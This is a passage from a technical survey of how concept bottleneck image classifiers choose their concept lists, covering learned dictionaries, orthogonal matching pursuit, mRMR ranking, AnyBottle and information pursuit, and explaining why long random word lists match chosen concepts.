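| K-means | 16.83 | 21.02 | 32.76 | 25.39 | 45.26 | 64.41 |
| Learned | 31.67 | 48.55 | 60.27 | 34.77 | 52.24 | 66.30 |

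On CUB, the learned list scores 20 to 25 points higher than random selection at every length. K-means and SVD, which select for variety in the text, do worse than random selection with 16 and 32 phrases. Yan and colleagues' explanation is that a short list needs phrases that distinguish the classes rather than phrases that differ from each other. The pool may contain many unusual phrases about nesting or diet, which are useless for photographs, and a rule that uses only text can't filter them out. The similarity rule comes last, as it did in LaBo's experiments with few training images, probably because it again tends to select phrases that fit all birds.

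On CIFAR-100, the learned list leads random selection by only 2 points with 32 phrases, even though random selection falls short of the 79.3% reached by a classifier trained on the image embeddings. The gap is probably small because the classes are so different that most phrases are useful. The 100 classes include whales, maple trees, telephones and tractors, and almost any phrase about wheels, petals or fur separates some of them from the rest, so 32 random phrases will usually include many useful distinctions. A random phrase about birds is less useful because it often describes something that most of the 200 species share, or a detail that CLIP can barely detect.

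Selection still matters on CIFAR-100 when the list is shorter: with eight phrases, the learned list scores 6.7 points higher than a random one. So the list length at which selection stops helping seems to depend on how similar the classes are. It is close to 32 phrases for CIFAR-100 but well above 32 for CUB.

The CLIP model matters as much as the selection rule. When Yan and colleagues tested different CLIP models with 32 learned phrases, accuracy on CUB ranged from 56% with the weakest models to 82.6% with the strongest. That difference is larger than the one between learned and random lists in the table. Accuracies from papers that use different CLIP models are therefore weak evidence of which selection method is better.

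### Does the penalty help?

Yan and colleagues also trained some dictionaries without the Mahalanobis penalty and others that replaced it with a penalty based on the average cosine distance to the phrases. These are the results on CUB.

| Training loss | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 31.67 | 48.55 | 55.88 | 60.73 |
| With cosine penalty | 28.96 | 47.35 | 58.27 | 63.25 |
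| With Mahalanobis penalty | 30.76 | 47.87 | 60.27 | 64.25 |

The Mahalanobis penalty adds 4.4 points with 32 phrases and 3.5 with 64, but subtracts a little under a point with 8 and 16, which could be noise. The penalty may help more with larger dictionaries because more sets of vectors can produce the same result. The matrix $A$ above has 64 entries for K = 8 and 1,024 for K = 32, so without the penalty, more of the vectors may end up far from any phrase.

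The "learned" row in the earlier table shows the better result at each length, which came from training without the penalty for 8 and 16 phrases and with it for 32. Choosing the better run slightly overstates the method's performance but doesn't change the main conclusion. Even without the penalty, 32 learned phrases beat random selection on CUB by 15 points, so most of the advantage comes from training with class labels.

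### Does the pool have to be written for the task?

Yan and colleagues tested whether the pool has to come from the task's own class names by repeating the selection on CUB and CIFAR-100 with phrases GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's classes. They also tried pools made with ChatGPT.

| Dataset and list length | GPT-3, the task's own classes | GPT-3, ImageNet classes | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, K = 8 | 31.67 | 30.81 | 21.66 |
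| CUB, K = 16 | 48.55 | 49.29 | 40.28 |
| CUB, K = 32 | 60.27 | 60.41 | 47.46 |
| CIFAR-100, K = 8 | 34.77 | 33.80 | 33.79 |
| CIFAR-100, K = 16 | 52.24 | 51.01 | 51.26 |
| CIFAR-100, K = 32 | 66.30 | 65.61 | 67.06 |

The ImageNet pool does as well as the bird pool on CUB and is about a point worse on CIFAR-100. Training can evidently find useful phrases among many irrelevant ones, so one large pool could serve several tasks.

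But ImageNet overlaps with both of these datasets. It has dozens of bird classes, and Yan and colleagues chose CUB and CIFAR-100 for this test because ImageNet generally covers their classes. The result shows that nobody has to write phrases for each of the 200 species, but not that a pool of phrases about an unrelated subject would work.

Although the ChatGPT pool for CUB is entirely about birds, it does 13 points worse with 32 phrases. Yan and colleagues built it by combining ten colours with 44 shapes of body parts, which gives 440 phrases such as "green webbed legs". Many of these describe no real bird, and none mentions the stripes, eye rings or throat patches that appear in several phrases in the successful list. On CIFAR-100, where ChatGPT wrote its phrases for groups of related classes, its pool was as good as GPT-3's.

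The wording of the GPT-3 prompt also affects accuracy. With eight phrases on CUB, three versions of a sensible question gave accuracies between 30.4% and 32.7%. Asking for *useless* visual features of each species gave 19.6%, and asking for random features that distinguish birds gave 5.9%. A selection method can only choose from the phrases in the pool, so it can't add a distinction that the pool lacks.

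The comparison with human-written attributes is harder to interpret. A learned list of 16 phrases reached 48.6% accuracy, slightly above the 47.4% of a classifier trained on all 312 of CUB's yes-or-no annotations. When CLIP scored 32 of the human-written attributes instead, accuracy was 28.7%, less than half that of 32 learned phrases. However, Yan and colleagues chose those 32 by adding up the annotators' confidence over all images, which favours traits that most birds share. Their similarity rule also favours common traits, and it reached only 18.0% with 32 of GPT-3's phrases. The human-written attributes might therefore have done much better with a learned selection.

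Tapli and colleagues propose a measure of how well a pool of concepts suits a dataset, for use before any training. They standardize an image's concept scores, convert them with the softmax function into shares that add up to 1, and take the entropy of the shares. Low entropy means that a few concepts fit the image much better than the rest. Another version averages the scores over each class first, so it reflects the classes as well as the images. The highest possible entropy is the logarithm of the number of concepts, so a fair comparison needs pools of equal size. A concept that fits every class also counts as favourably as one that fits a single class, provided that few concepts stand out for each image.

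### Selecting words in two stages

*Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the Concept Selection Model, which uses no language model. Its pool is 13,933 nouns and adjectives from Visual Genome, a collection of about 100,000 images with text descriptions. The pool is the same for every task, so the method must discard nearly all of it.

A first, rough stage reduces the pool to 1,000 words without using class labels. It keeps the words whose CLIP scores vary most over the training images, for the same reason that Kim and colleagues reward a high standard deviation. Only about 1,000 words in the pool have a variance above 0.3.

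Picking the top 1,000 directly would give many synonyms, since "dog" and "puppy" vary together. After each choice, the method therefore removes the chosen word's direction from every image embedding. For embeddings of length 1, the update is

$$v \leftarrow v - (v \cdot t)\,t,$$

where $t$ is the text embedding of the chosen word. Once "dog" is on the list, the score for "puppy" reflects only what distinguishes it from "dog". The method then recomputes all the variances and picks the next word.

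The second stage uses class labels. Each of the 1,000 words gets a trainable number $m_i$, which a sigmoid turns into a weight between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each concept score by its weight and trains the weights together with a linear layer. It then keeps the words with the highest weights and trains a new linear layer on those alone. Unlike Yan and colleagues' dictionary, this procedure selects from real words throughout, so it has no vectors to replace at the end. However, the weights are only a rough guide to importance, because halving a word's weight and doubling its coefficients in the linear layer leaves every prediction unchanged. Only the complexity penalty on the linear layer discourages this.

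The final list has two words per class, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had nearly stopped rising at that size. The table compares the method with the same number of random words and with words linked to the class names in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The LAD datasets are five parts of a collection with annotated attributes.

| Dataset | Random words | ConceptNet | Concept Selection Model | Linear probe |
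|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 87.0 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.2 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| LAD animals | 88.7 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| LAD electronics | 82.7 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 94.0 |
| LAD food | 70.7 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| LAD hairstyles | 24.8 | 12.7 | 40.8 | 51.8 |
| LAD vehicles | 81.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 93.0 |

The selected words beat random ones by 25 points on CIFAR-10, where the list has 20 words, but by only 2 points on CIFAR-100, where it has 200.

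Some of the accuracy comes from class names in the list. The words that vary most among those selected for CIFAR-10 include "frog" and "airplane", which are two of its ten classes. For the animals, they include "leopard" and "pelican". LaBo would have filtered out class names, and a list that contains them is partly an ordinary CLIP classifier. This makes the 97.1% with 20 words hard to compare with the 88.0% that Yan and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 with 20 phrases, as does the larger CLIP model behind the first figure.

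Shang and colleagues tested each stage's contribution by asking 20 volunteers which of four words was most prominent in an image. One of the four was among the image's five highest-scoring concepts, and the volunteers picked it 69.5% of the time with the full method, 63.0% without the second stage and 51.5% without the first. With 200 answers per version, the difference between 69.5% and 63.0% could easily be chance, but the first stage clearly helps. Removing synonyms probably accounts for some of its benefit, since a question that offers both "dog" and "puppy" has no single right answer.

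### How much supervision each method needs

None of these methods needs images annotated with concepts, but they differ in what else they use.

| Method | Source of the pool | Information used for selection |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | Language model, prompted with the task's class names | Class averages over labelled images, and similarity between phrases |
| Yan and colleagues | Language model, prompted with class names from this task or a related one | Class labels of the training images |
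| Concept Selection Model | Words from Visual Genome | Unlabelled images for the first stage, class labels for the second |
| Stammer and colleagues | Unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder | Outputs of a classifier already trained on the task |

LaBo relies least on labels, because it only estimates an average for each class and concept. Training a dictionary or a set of weights means fitting thousands of numbers, which is harder to do reliably with a handful of images per class. Stammer and colleagues select features that help reproduce an existing classifier's predictions. They note that if the classifier relies on an accidental feature of the images, the bottleneck will too.

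Concepts can also be selected without labelled images. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* scores each concept's importance using only the text embeddings of the class names, by averaging how strongly the concept responds to them. On CUB, lists of 50 and 100 concepts chosen by this score performed much better than random lists of the same size. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead uses unlabelled images and picks the concepts whose text embeddings, in a weighted sum, best reconstruct the image embeddings.

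Concept annotations still allow high accuracy with a very short list. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 72.1% on CUB with 16 human-annotated concepts. With 16 phrases, Yan and colleagues reached 48.6% using their usual CLIP model and 73.3% using the strongest model they tried, so a better vision-language model may make up for much of the missing annotation.

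## How do methods add concepts one at a time and decide when to stop?

Yan and colleagues fix the length of their list before training, and LaBo's objective cannot determine how many concepts a class needs. Another approach adds concepts one at a time. After each addition, an algorithm works out what the list still fails to explain and looks for the concept that best explains this remainder. This tends to exclude near-duplicates of concepts already on the list, because they explain little of the remainder. The algorithm can stop when the remainder is small. LaBo's greedy algorithm also adds concepts one at a time, but it never checks whether the list can reproduce anything about the images or classes.

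### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Several of these methods adapt orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), an algorithm from signal processing. It approximates a target, which is a list of numbers, by a weighted sum of a few items from a large collection:

1. Start with an empty list. The residual, meaning the part of the target that the list doesn't explain, is the whole target.
2. Scale every candidate to length 1, compute its dot product with the residual, and add the candidate with the largest absolute value.
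3. Find the weights that bring the sum of all the listed items as close as possible to the target (least squares).
4. Subtract this sum from the target to get the new residual, and return to step 2.

*Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, 2023) gives two common stopping rules, which end the search either after a fixed number of rounds or once the residual's length falls below a threshold.

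Suppose a classifier gives three photographs the scores 5, 2 and 0.5 for "arctic tern", and OMP has to reproduce these scores from concepts. The concept scores below are invented, and each concept's scores form a vector of length 1.

| Concept | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Dot product, round 1 | Dot product, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black cap | 1 | 0 | 0 | **5.00** | – |
| top of the head is black | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 | 4.94 | 0.14 |
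| deeply forked tail | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.60 | **1.60** |

Round 1 picks "black cap" with a weight of 5, which leaves a residual of (0, 2, 0.5). The second phrase about the cap scored almost as high as the first, but adding it now would barely reduce the residual, so round 2 picks the tail. Step 3 then recalculates both weights. The tail gets 2.5, and the cap drops from 5 to 3.5 because the tail now accounts for part of the first photograph's score. The residual is now (0, 0, 0.5), and its squared length has fallen from 29.25 at the start to 4.25 after round 1 and 0.25 after round 2. Ranking the phrases by their first-round scores alone would have selected both cap phrases and left a squared error of 4.

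OMP can underrate a candidate that mostly overlaps with the list. In round 2, "top of the head is black" scores only 0.14, yet with a large enough weight its one new component could explain all of the remaining 0.5 in the third photograph. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive a variant that divides the dot product by the length of the candidate's new part, which ranks candidates by how much they would reduce the error. The two versions recovered the right items about equally often in their simulations, but those candidates were random vectors. The choice of version could matter more for a pool of phrases, which has many near-duplicates. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) points out that the extra division makes it hard to transfer OMP's mathematical guarantees to the variant.

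### Explaining the image

The January 2026 paper *Concepts from Representations* takes the image embeddings as its target and selects one list for all images. If $v_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $t_c$ the text embedding of concept $c$, the list should minimise

$$\sum_{i} \min_{\beta_i} \Big\lVert v_i - \sum_{c \in C} \beta_{i,c}\, t_c \Big\rVert^2.$$

All images share the same concepts, but the weights $\beta_{i,c}$ can differ from image to image. Each round adds the concept that lowers the total error most. To avoid inverting a matrix for every candidate, the algorithm inverts one matrix per round and adjusts the result for each candidate with fast multiplications. The printed pseudocode maximises the error in the first round, which is presumably a misprint, since the derivation and all later rounds minimise it.

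Selecting without labels can favor irrelevant concepts because an embedding also encodes the background and lighting. For example, a phrase about branches may reduce the error more than one about beaks. To prevent this, the method relies on an earlier step in which a language model rates each candidate from 1 to 10 for the task, with instructions to avoid unrelated backgrounds. Only candidates rated above 6 enter the pool.

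The algorithm stops when the list reaches a preset length or when every remaining candidate is an exact weighted sum of concepts already on the list. The main experiments use a CLIP model whose embeddings have 768 numbers, so the list can grow to as many as 768 concepts before the second rule applies. That rule therefore does little to produce a short list, and in practice the user chooses the length.

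Stopping when the residual falls below a threshold may not be better. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), which rebuilds each image's embedding from a few words with nonnegative weights, found that the rebuilt embeddings classified images almost as well as CLIP's own but had low cosine similarity to them. Much of the residual apparently has little to do with the class, so an algorithm that kept going until the residual was small would add concepts that don't improve classification.

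In *Concepts from Representations*, the selected lists outperformed random lists and k-means, especially when short. The paper's main accuracy figure, an average of 86.97% over 11 datasets against 87.38% for a linear probe, is less relevant to short lists. After selection, the method runs OMP again on each image to compute that image's concept scores, and the implementation allows at least 650 nonzero scores per image. With 650 independent phrases in a 768-dimensional space, the rebuilt embedding can be nearly identical to the original, so the classifier is close to a linear probe.

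### Explaining the label

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, from May 2026, ranks human-annotated concepts by how much they reveal about the class. Mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. If $S$ is the list so far, the next concept is the one that maximises

$$I(c; y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{c' \in S} I(c; c').$$

The first term is the concept's relevance to the class $y$, and the second is its average redundancy with the concepts already listed. The rule is called mRMR, for "minimum redundancy, maximum relevance". Unlike OMP, it computes no residual and compares concepts only in pairs.

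Averaging the redundancy weakens the penalty as the list grows. For example, a yes-or-no concept that splits the classes evenly has a relevance of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the highest possible. If an exact copy of it is already on a list of 50 otherwise unrelated concepts, the penalty is 0.693/50, or 0.014. OMP always gives an exact duplicate a score of 0, but with the averaged penalty the duplicate still scores 0.679 and would probably be chosen next, although it adds no information.

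Some applications benefit from redundancy. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) modifies OMP to *reward* similarity to the concepts already chosen, so that the words in an explanation fit together. A classifier's concept list should instead avoid redundancy, because each concept should help the classifier make distinctions that the other concepts don't.

The mRMR ranking has no stopping rule. All 112 concepts on CUB have positive scores, so a cutoff at zero would keep all of them. Training produces a separate linear layer for each of several list lengths, such as the first 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the user can pick a length afterwards. The model is named after Russian dolls because these lists are nested. All the layers share one network that scores the concepts. The order matters most for the shortest lists. With eight concepts on CUB, the ranked order reached an F1 score (a measure that combines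 precision and recall) of about 34% and a random order about 3%, while with all 112 the two were equal. The standard model reaches 63.2% accuracy with 16 concepts. The 72.1% in the comparison with Yan and colleagues comes from a variant that trains the concept scores first and the linear layers afterwards.

The published rankings contain two apparent errors. One is on CUB, where "orange bill" ranks second with a relevance of 0.6930. A concept's relevance cannot exceed its own entropy, so this value is possible only if 49% to 51% of the images show an orange bill. Far fewer than half of these birds have one, so the concept names are probably on the wrong columns. That wouldn't change the accuracies, but it would mislead anyone reading the list.

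The other error affects the CelebA result. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and the task is to predict "attractive" from the others. But the ranking includes "attractive" itself, in first place. Once the label is selected, every other concept's relevance equals its redundancy, so they all score 0 and the next pick is arbitrary. The second concept is "5 o'clock shadow", with a score of 0.0000. The paper reports nearly perfect accuracy on CelebA after a person corrects three concepts, but the first correction gives the model the true label.

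The paper also claims that its ordering reduces the expected number of corrections from an amount proportional to K to one proportional to $\log K$. The proof assumes that a person corrects concepts in the listed order, one level at a time, until the prediction is right. Each level makes the list $r$ times as long, and the probability of having to stop at a given level falls by a factor $\gamma$ per level. If the first level has $k_1$ concepts and there are $L$ levels, the expected cost is at most a constant times

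$$k_1 \sum_{i=1}^{L} (r\gamma)^{i-1}.$$

If $r\gamma$ is below 1, the sum stays bounded however long the list is. If it is above 1, the sum grows as $K^{1+\log_r \gamma}$. The sum grows as $\log K$ only if $r\gamma$ is exactly 1, because every level then adds the same amount and the number of levels is proportional to $\log K$.

On CUB, the fitted $\gamma$ is 0.9636, and the fitted curve accounts for only about half the variation. With levels that double in length, $r\gamma$ would be 1.93 and the cost would grow as $K^{0.95}$, which is almost proportional to K. The simulated corrections are more encouraging than the theorem, with accuracy on CUB reaching 88.7% after the first 16 concepts were corrected and 98.5% after 32. However, if the annotations are the usual species-level ones, each correction describes the species rather than the bird in the photograph, which makes the task easier than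 it would be for a real expert.

### Explaining a classifier's outputs

AnyBottle (Stammer et al., October 2026) grows a concept bottleneck, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, an ordinary neural network that has already learned the task. Both use the same frozen image encoder, a variant of CLIP that embeds each patch of the image as well as the whole image.

The candidate concepts are the 8,192 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on patches from a general image collection. Stammer and colleagues then fine-tune the autoencoder for each task so that the teacher gives similar outputs for the original embedding and its reconstruction. A feature's concept score for an image is its highest activation on any patch.

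Let $Y_T$ be the teacher's outputs, with a row for each training image and a column for each class, and let $C_S$ hold the images' scores on the selected concepts. Each round starts by fitting $C_S$ to $Y_T$ by least squares, together with a constant term. The residual is

$$R = Y_T - [\,C_S,\, \mathbf{1}\,]\,\hat{W},$$

where $\hat{W}$ contains the fitted weights. Without the constant, a feature that is active on every image could look useful simply because it matches the teacher's average output.

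AnyBottle next restricts the candidates to features found where the student is missing something:

1. It takes the 200 images with the largest residuals.
2. For each one, it estimates which patches most influence the teacher's score for the correct class and which ones contribute to the student's score. Patches that matter only to the teacher are blind spots.
3. It finds the features that are most active in the blind spots, and discards those that turn up in fewer than three images.
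4. It ranks the rest by average activation times $\log(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of images in which the feature turned up, and keeps the top 30.

If $c_j$ is the list of feature $j$'s scores over all the images, each remaining feature gets the score

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert},$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. This is OMP's dot product, computed for each class and combined into one length. The feature with the highest score joins the list, and the student's linear layer gets some further training. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

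Selection ends when any of these conditions holds:

- no candidate survives the restriction, or all the scores are negligible;
- the student's validation accuracy comes within a set tolerance of the teacher's, 0.1 percentage points by default;
- neither validation accuracy nor the share of the teacher's output that the list explains has improved for 10 or 20 rounds;
- the number of rounds reaches a limit of 300 or 500.

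AnyBottle then goes back to the list that had the best validation accuracy. Raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 points shortened the Imagenette list from 34 concepts to 25 and lowered test accuracy by 0.6 points. The same change had no effect for ten dog breeds, because a different rule had already ended the search.

Finally, AnyBottle retrains the linear layer with nested dropout. In each training step, it draws a random length, sets the scores of all concepts beyond that length to zero, and trains the layer to predict the class from the rest. The layer learns to work with the first 5 concepts, the first 20 or the whole list. AnyBottle uses this one layer for every length, while Matryoshka models train a separate layer for each.

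The next table compares the full method with a version that picks each new concept at random. Gaps are differences from the teacher's accuracy in percentage points, averaged over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Concepts, AnyBottle | Gap | Concepts, random picks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34.0 | +0.3 | 184.7 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37.0 | −1.8 | 128.7 | −1.4 |
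| 15 machines | 110.0 | +0.3 | 265.0 | +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76.0 | −0.3 | 150.0 | −0.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 166.0 | +1.1 | 230.7 | +1.0 |
| 7 skin lesions | 447.0 | −2.2 | 428.3 | −11.7 |
| **Average** | **145.0** | **−0.4** | **231.3** | **−2.1** |

On the first five datasets, random picks are about as accurate but need an average of 192 concepts instead of 85. On the skin lesion dataset, the list is no shorter than the random one but far more accurate. Almost all of the difference in the average gap comes from this dataset.

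Stammer and colleagues also compare AnyBottle with a linear probe on the same dictionary. AnyBottle uses 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than the probe's active features on the first five datasets, and about half as many on skin lesions. But the probe isn't trained to use few concepts, so the comparison overstates the benefit of any selection method. Compared with random selection under the same stopping rules, which is a stricter baseline, AnyBottle uses 1.4 to 5.4 times fewer concepts on the five datasets.

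As parts of the method are removed one after another, the average list grows from 145.0 concepts to 165.7 without prefiltering of the candidates, to 190.5 when the restriction to blind spots is also dropped, and to 231.3 when random picks also replace the scoring formula. Fine-tuning the autoencoder can matter as much as selection. Without it, AnyBottle needs 81 concepts on Imagenette instead of 34, and on skin lesions it falls 12.4 points short of the teacher. Part of the reduction in list size therefore comes from adapting the concept pool to the teacher.

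Stammer and colleagues attribute the trouble with skin lesions to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. The teacher's influence is clearer in a text experiment, where the teacher sorted sentences from medical abstracts into five kinds with only about 28% accuracy. AnyBottle reached 43.8% with 23 concepts, whereas a probe trained on the same kind of features reached 70.9%.

Even a more accurate teacher can rely on shortcuts, and Stammer and colleagues concede that AnyBottle then reproduces them. If the teacher recognises woodland birds by the trees behind them, the trees will become a blind spot, and the search will look for a concept that covers them.

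### Budgets that vary by image

With nested dropout, the number of concepts can also depend on the image. AnyBottle can go through its list in order and stop once one class's predicted probability passes a threshold. In Stammer and colleagues' examples, a gorilla image needed two concepts to pass 90% and a boxer dog image needed three. A polar bear image needed five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. The order is the same for every image, so a person only has to check one short list.

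Information pursuit chooses a new order for each image, like a player in a game of twenty questions. Given the answers so far, it picks the query $q$ whose answer would reveal most about the class:

$$q_{k+1} = \arg\max_{q}\; I\big(q(X);\, Y \mid \text{answers to } q_1, \dots, q_k\big).$$

Information Pursuit stops when the probability of one class exceeds $1 - \varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$ that the user sets. Computing the mutual information for thousands of queries at every step is slow, so *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to choose the next query and another to predict the class from the answers. GPT-3 generates the queries, and the answers are CLIP scores.

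On CIFAR-10, this method reached 86.8% accuracy with an average of five queries per image and 94.1% with 30. The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues reached 86.4% with about 30 concepts. On harder datasets the method did worse than that model, with 63.6% against 74.3% on CUB and 67.1% against 72.0% on ImageNet, which Chan and colleagues attribute to noise in CLIP's scores. Their method also matched LaBo on three datasets with 2% to 5% as many queries. These counts are per image, though, and vetting the whole model would mean checking pools of 24,960 to 46,845 phrases. The network that predicts the class is also nonlinear, so there is no table of weights to show how each answer affects the result.

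Class names still need to be removed from the pool of queries, although Chan and colleagues argue that information pursuit makes concept filters unnecessary. A query that names a class, such as "is it a blue jay?", provides little information when there are many classes. With 200 equally likely species, it provides about 0.03 nats, compared with 0.69 for a question that splits them in half. But once only the blue jay and one other species remain, the same query identifies the species, and no query could be more informative.

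OMP can also choose concepts separately for each image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use their variant as a substitute for information pursuit that needs less computation. It rebuilds the image's embedding from concept phrases, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the phrases' weights. Because it selects phrases to match the image without considering the class, it can combine concepts that make no sense together, such as "animal" and "vehicle" for a cat.

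Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, prevent this by arranging the concepts in a tree. The search can only move from a concept to one of its subdivisions, for example from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat", and it keeps several partial paths open so that one early mistake does not ruin the result. On ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, this method recovered the correct path more accurately than plain OMP. It also classified ImageNet images more accurately when there were few training images per class. But each path ends at a class, and the dictionary comes from the average image embedding of each class, so the last concept in the explanation is itself a class label.

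## Why do random words match chosen concepts when the list is long?

Most papers on concept selection judge a list by how accurately it classifies images. Yan and colleagues tested how much this accuracy depends on the words. They made phrases of one to five words picked at random from the whole English vocabulary and used them as the concepts of a bottleneck for CUB. With 512 phrases, the random list was as accurate as a list of GPT-3's attributes. With 256 it lost little accuracy, but with 64 its accuracy dropped sharply.

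Another test used phrases that combined one to three random colours with the word "wings". These phrases concern birds but contain too little information to identify 200 species. They did worse than random words on long lists and better on short ones. Being on the right subject evidently helps when the list is short, but variety matters more when it is long.

The length at which random words catch up is no accident. The CLIP model in this experiment produces embeddings of 512 numbers.

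### Recovering an embedding from meaningless scores

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a photograph had the embedding (0.6, 0.8), the phrase "gravel Tuesday" had (1, 0), and "lantern opinion" had (0.8, 0.6). The photograph's scores are then 0.6 and 0.96. The first score is the embedding's first number, and the second number can be calculated from both scores: (0.96 − 0.8 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.8. The two scores therefore contain all the information in the embedding, even though the phrases are meaningless. With "gravel Tuesday" alone, a photograph at (0.6, −0.8) would get the same score as the first one, and no classifier could tell them apart.

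The same holds for embeddings of d numbers. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the text embeddings of K phrases, so that an image with embedding $v$ has the scores $s = Tv$. If d of the phrases are linearly independent, meaning that none of their embeddings is a weighted sum of the others, then $T$ has a pseudoinverse $T^{+}$ that undoes it:

$$v = T^{+}s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W_p\,v = (W_p T^{+})\,s.$$

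Here $W_p$ is the weight matrix of a linear probe. A bottleneck with linear-layer weights $W_p T^{+}$ gives exactly the same outputs as the probe, whatever the phrases mean.

Yan and colleagues suspect that random words work because their embeddings are nearly orthogonal (at right angles). The argument does not require this, since the two phrases in the example have a cosine of 0.8. But similar phrases make recovery harder in practice. If "lantern opinion" had the embedding (0.99, 0.14), recovering the second number would take weights of about 7 instead of at most 1.7. Training may never reach such large weights, especially if it penalises them or stops early. This probably explains why long lists of coloured wings do badly.

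### What a random list loses when it is shorter

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how well random concepts can work at any list length. Let $f(z) = w^{\top}z + b$ be any linear function of an image embedding $z$ with d numbers, such as a probe's output for one class. Replace the text embeddings with k random directions, whose entries are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, and approximate $f$ as well as possible by a linear function of the k scores. Theorem 4.1 limits the average squared error $E(k)$ of this approximation:

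$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 & \text{if } k < d,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } k \ge d. \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which is their variance in the direction where they vary most. The theorem assumes that the embeddings have nonzero variance in every direction.

The proof for k < d has four steps:

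1. A suitable constant term removes the average error, so only the variance of the error remains. If $G$ is the matrix of random directions and $a$ contains the weights on the scores, this is the variance of $(w - G^{\top}a)^{\top}z$.
2. This variance is at most $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w - G^{\top}a \rVert^2$, because no direction varies more than the most variable one.
3. The best $a$ makes $G^{\top}a$ equal to the part of $w$ that lies in the space spanned by the k directions. The rest of $w$ is the error.
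4. A Gaussian distribution favours no direction, so on average each of d perpendicular axes accounts for 1/d of the squared length of $w$. The random directions cover k axes and miss a share of (d − k)/d.

With d or more directions, the pseudoinverse recovers the embedding exactly. For several classes, the errors simply add up.

The table evaluates the bound for d = 512, as a share of its value for an empty list, $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w \rVert^2$.

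| Random concepts | Bound on the error | Random words on CUB, according to Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.5% | accuracy drops sharply |
| 256 | 50% | little loss |
| 512 | 0% | equal to GPT-3's attributes |

At 256 concepts the bound still allows half the error, although accuracy has barely fallen. One reason for this gap is that a classifier only needs the right class to have the highest output, so the outputs don't have to be exact. Another is that the bound treats every direction as if it varied as much as the most variable one, while real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others.

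*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all the embeddings lie in a subspace with m dimensions, m random directions are enough for exact recovery. For example, if a dataset's 512-number embeddings lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, 100 random concepts would lose nothing, while the bound would still be 80%. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, random directions came closer to the accuracy of a classifier without a bottleneck as K grew, and real concepts did only marginally better at the same K.

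The k in the theorem is the total number of concepts, and every class may use all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a model that has thousands of concepts but only 30 nonzero weights per class. Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing models by the number of concepts each class uses.

Text embeddings aren't random Gaussian directions. This hardly matters for lists of at least $d$ phrases, because any phrases that span the whole space allow exact recovery. It matters a great deal for shorter lists. Phrases about wings can capture less of $w$ than random directions would. Selection is worthwhile because a well-chosen list can capture more.

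### How long is long enough?

Wang and Paschke repeated the comparison on five datasets with phrases from an English dictionary. They used the same CLIP model as Yan and colleagues and made the random list as long as LaBo's. UCF-101 shows human actions, and TinyImageNet contains small pictures of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
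| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 94.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 77.53 |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 95.00 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 75.25 |
| CUB | 400 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 71.68 |

On CIFAR-10, 60 random phrases come within 2 points of LaBo, although 60 is only 12% of the embedding dimension. On CUB, 400 random phrases are 13 points behind LaBo. CIFAR-10's ten classes probably differ in the directions where the embeddings vary most, and even a few random phrases capture some of that variation. Bird species differ in finer details, which may account for little of the variation and require large weights to recover.

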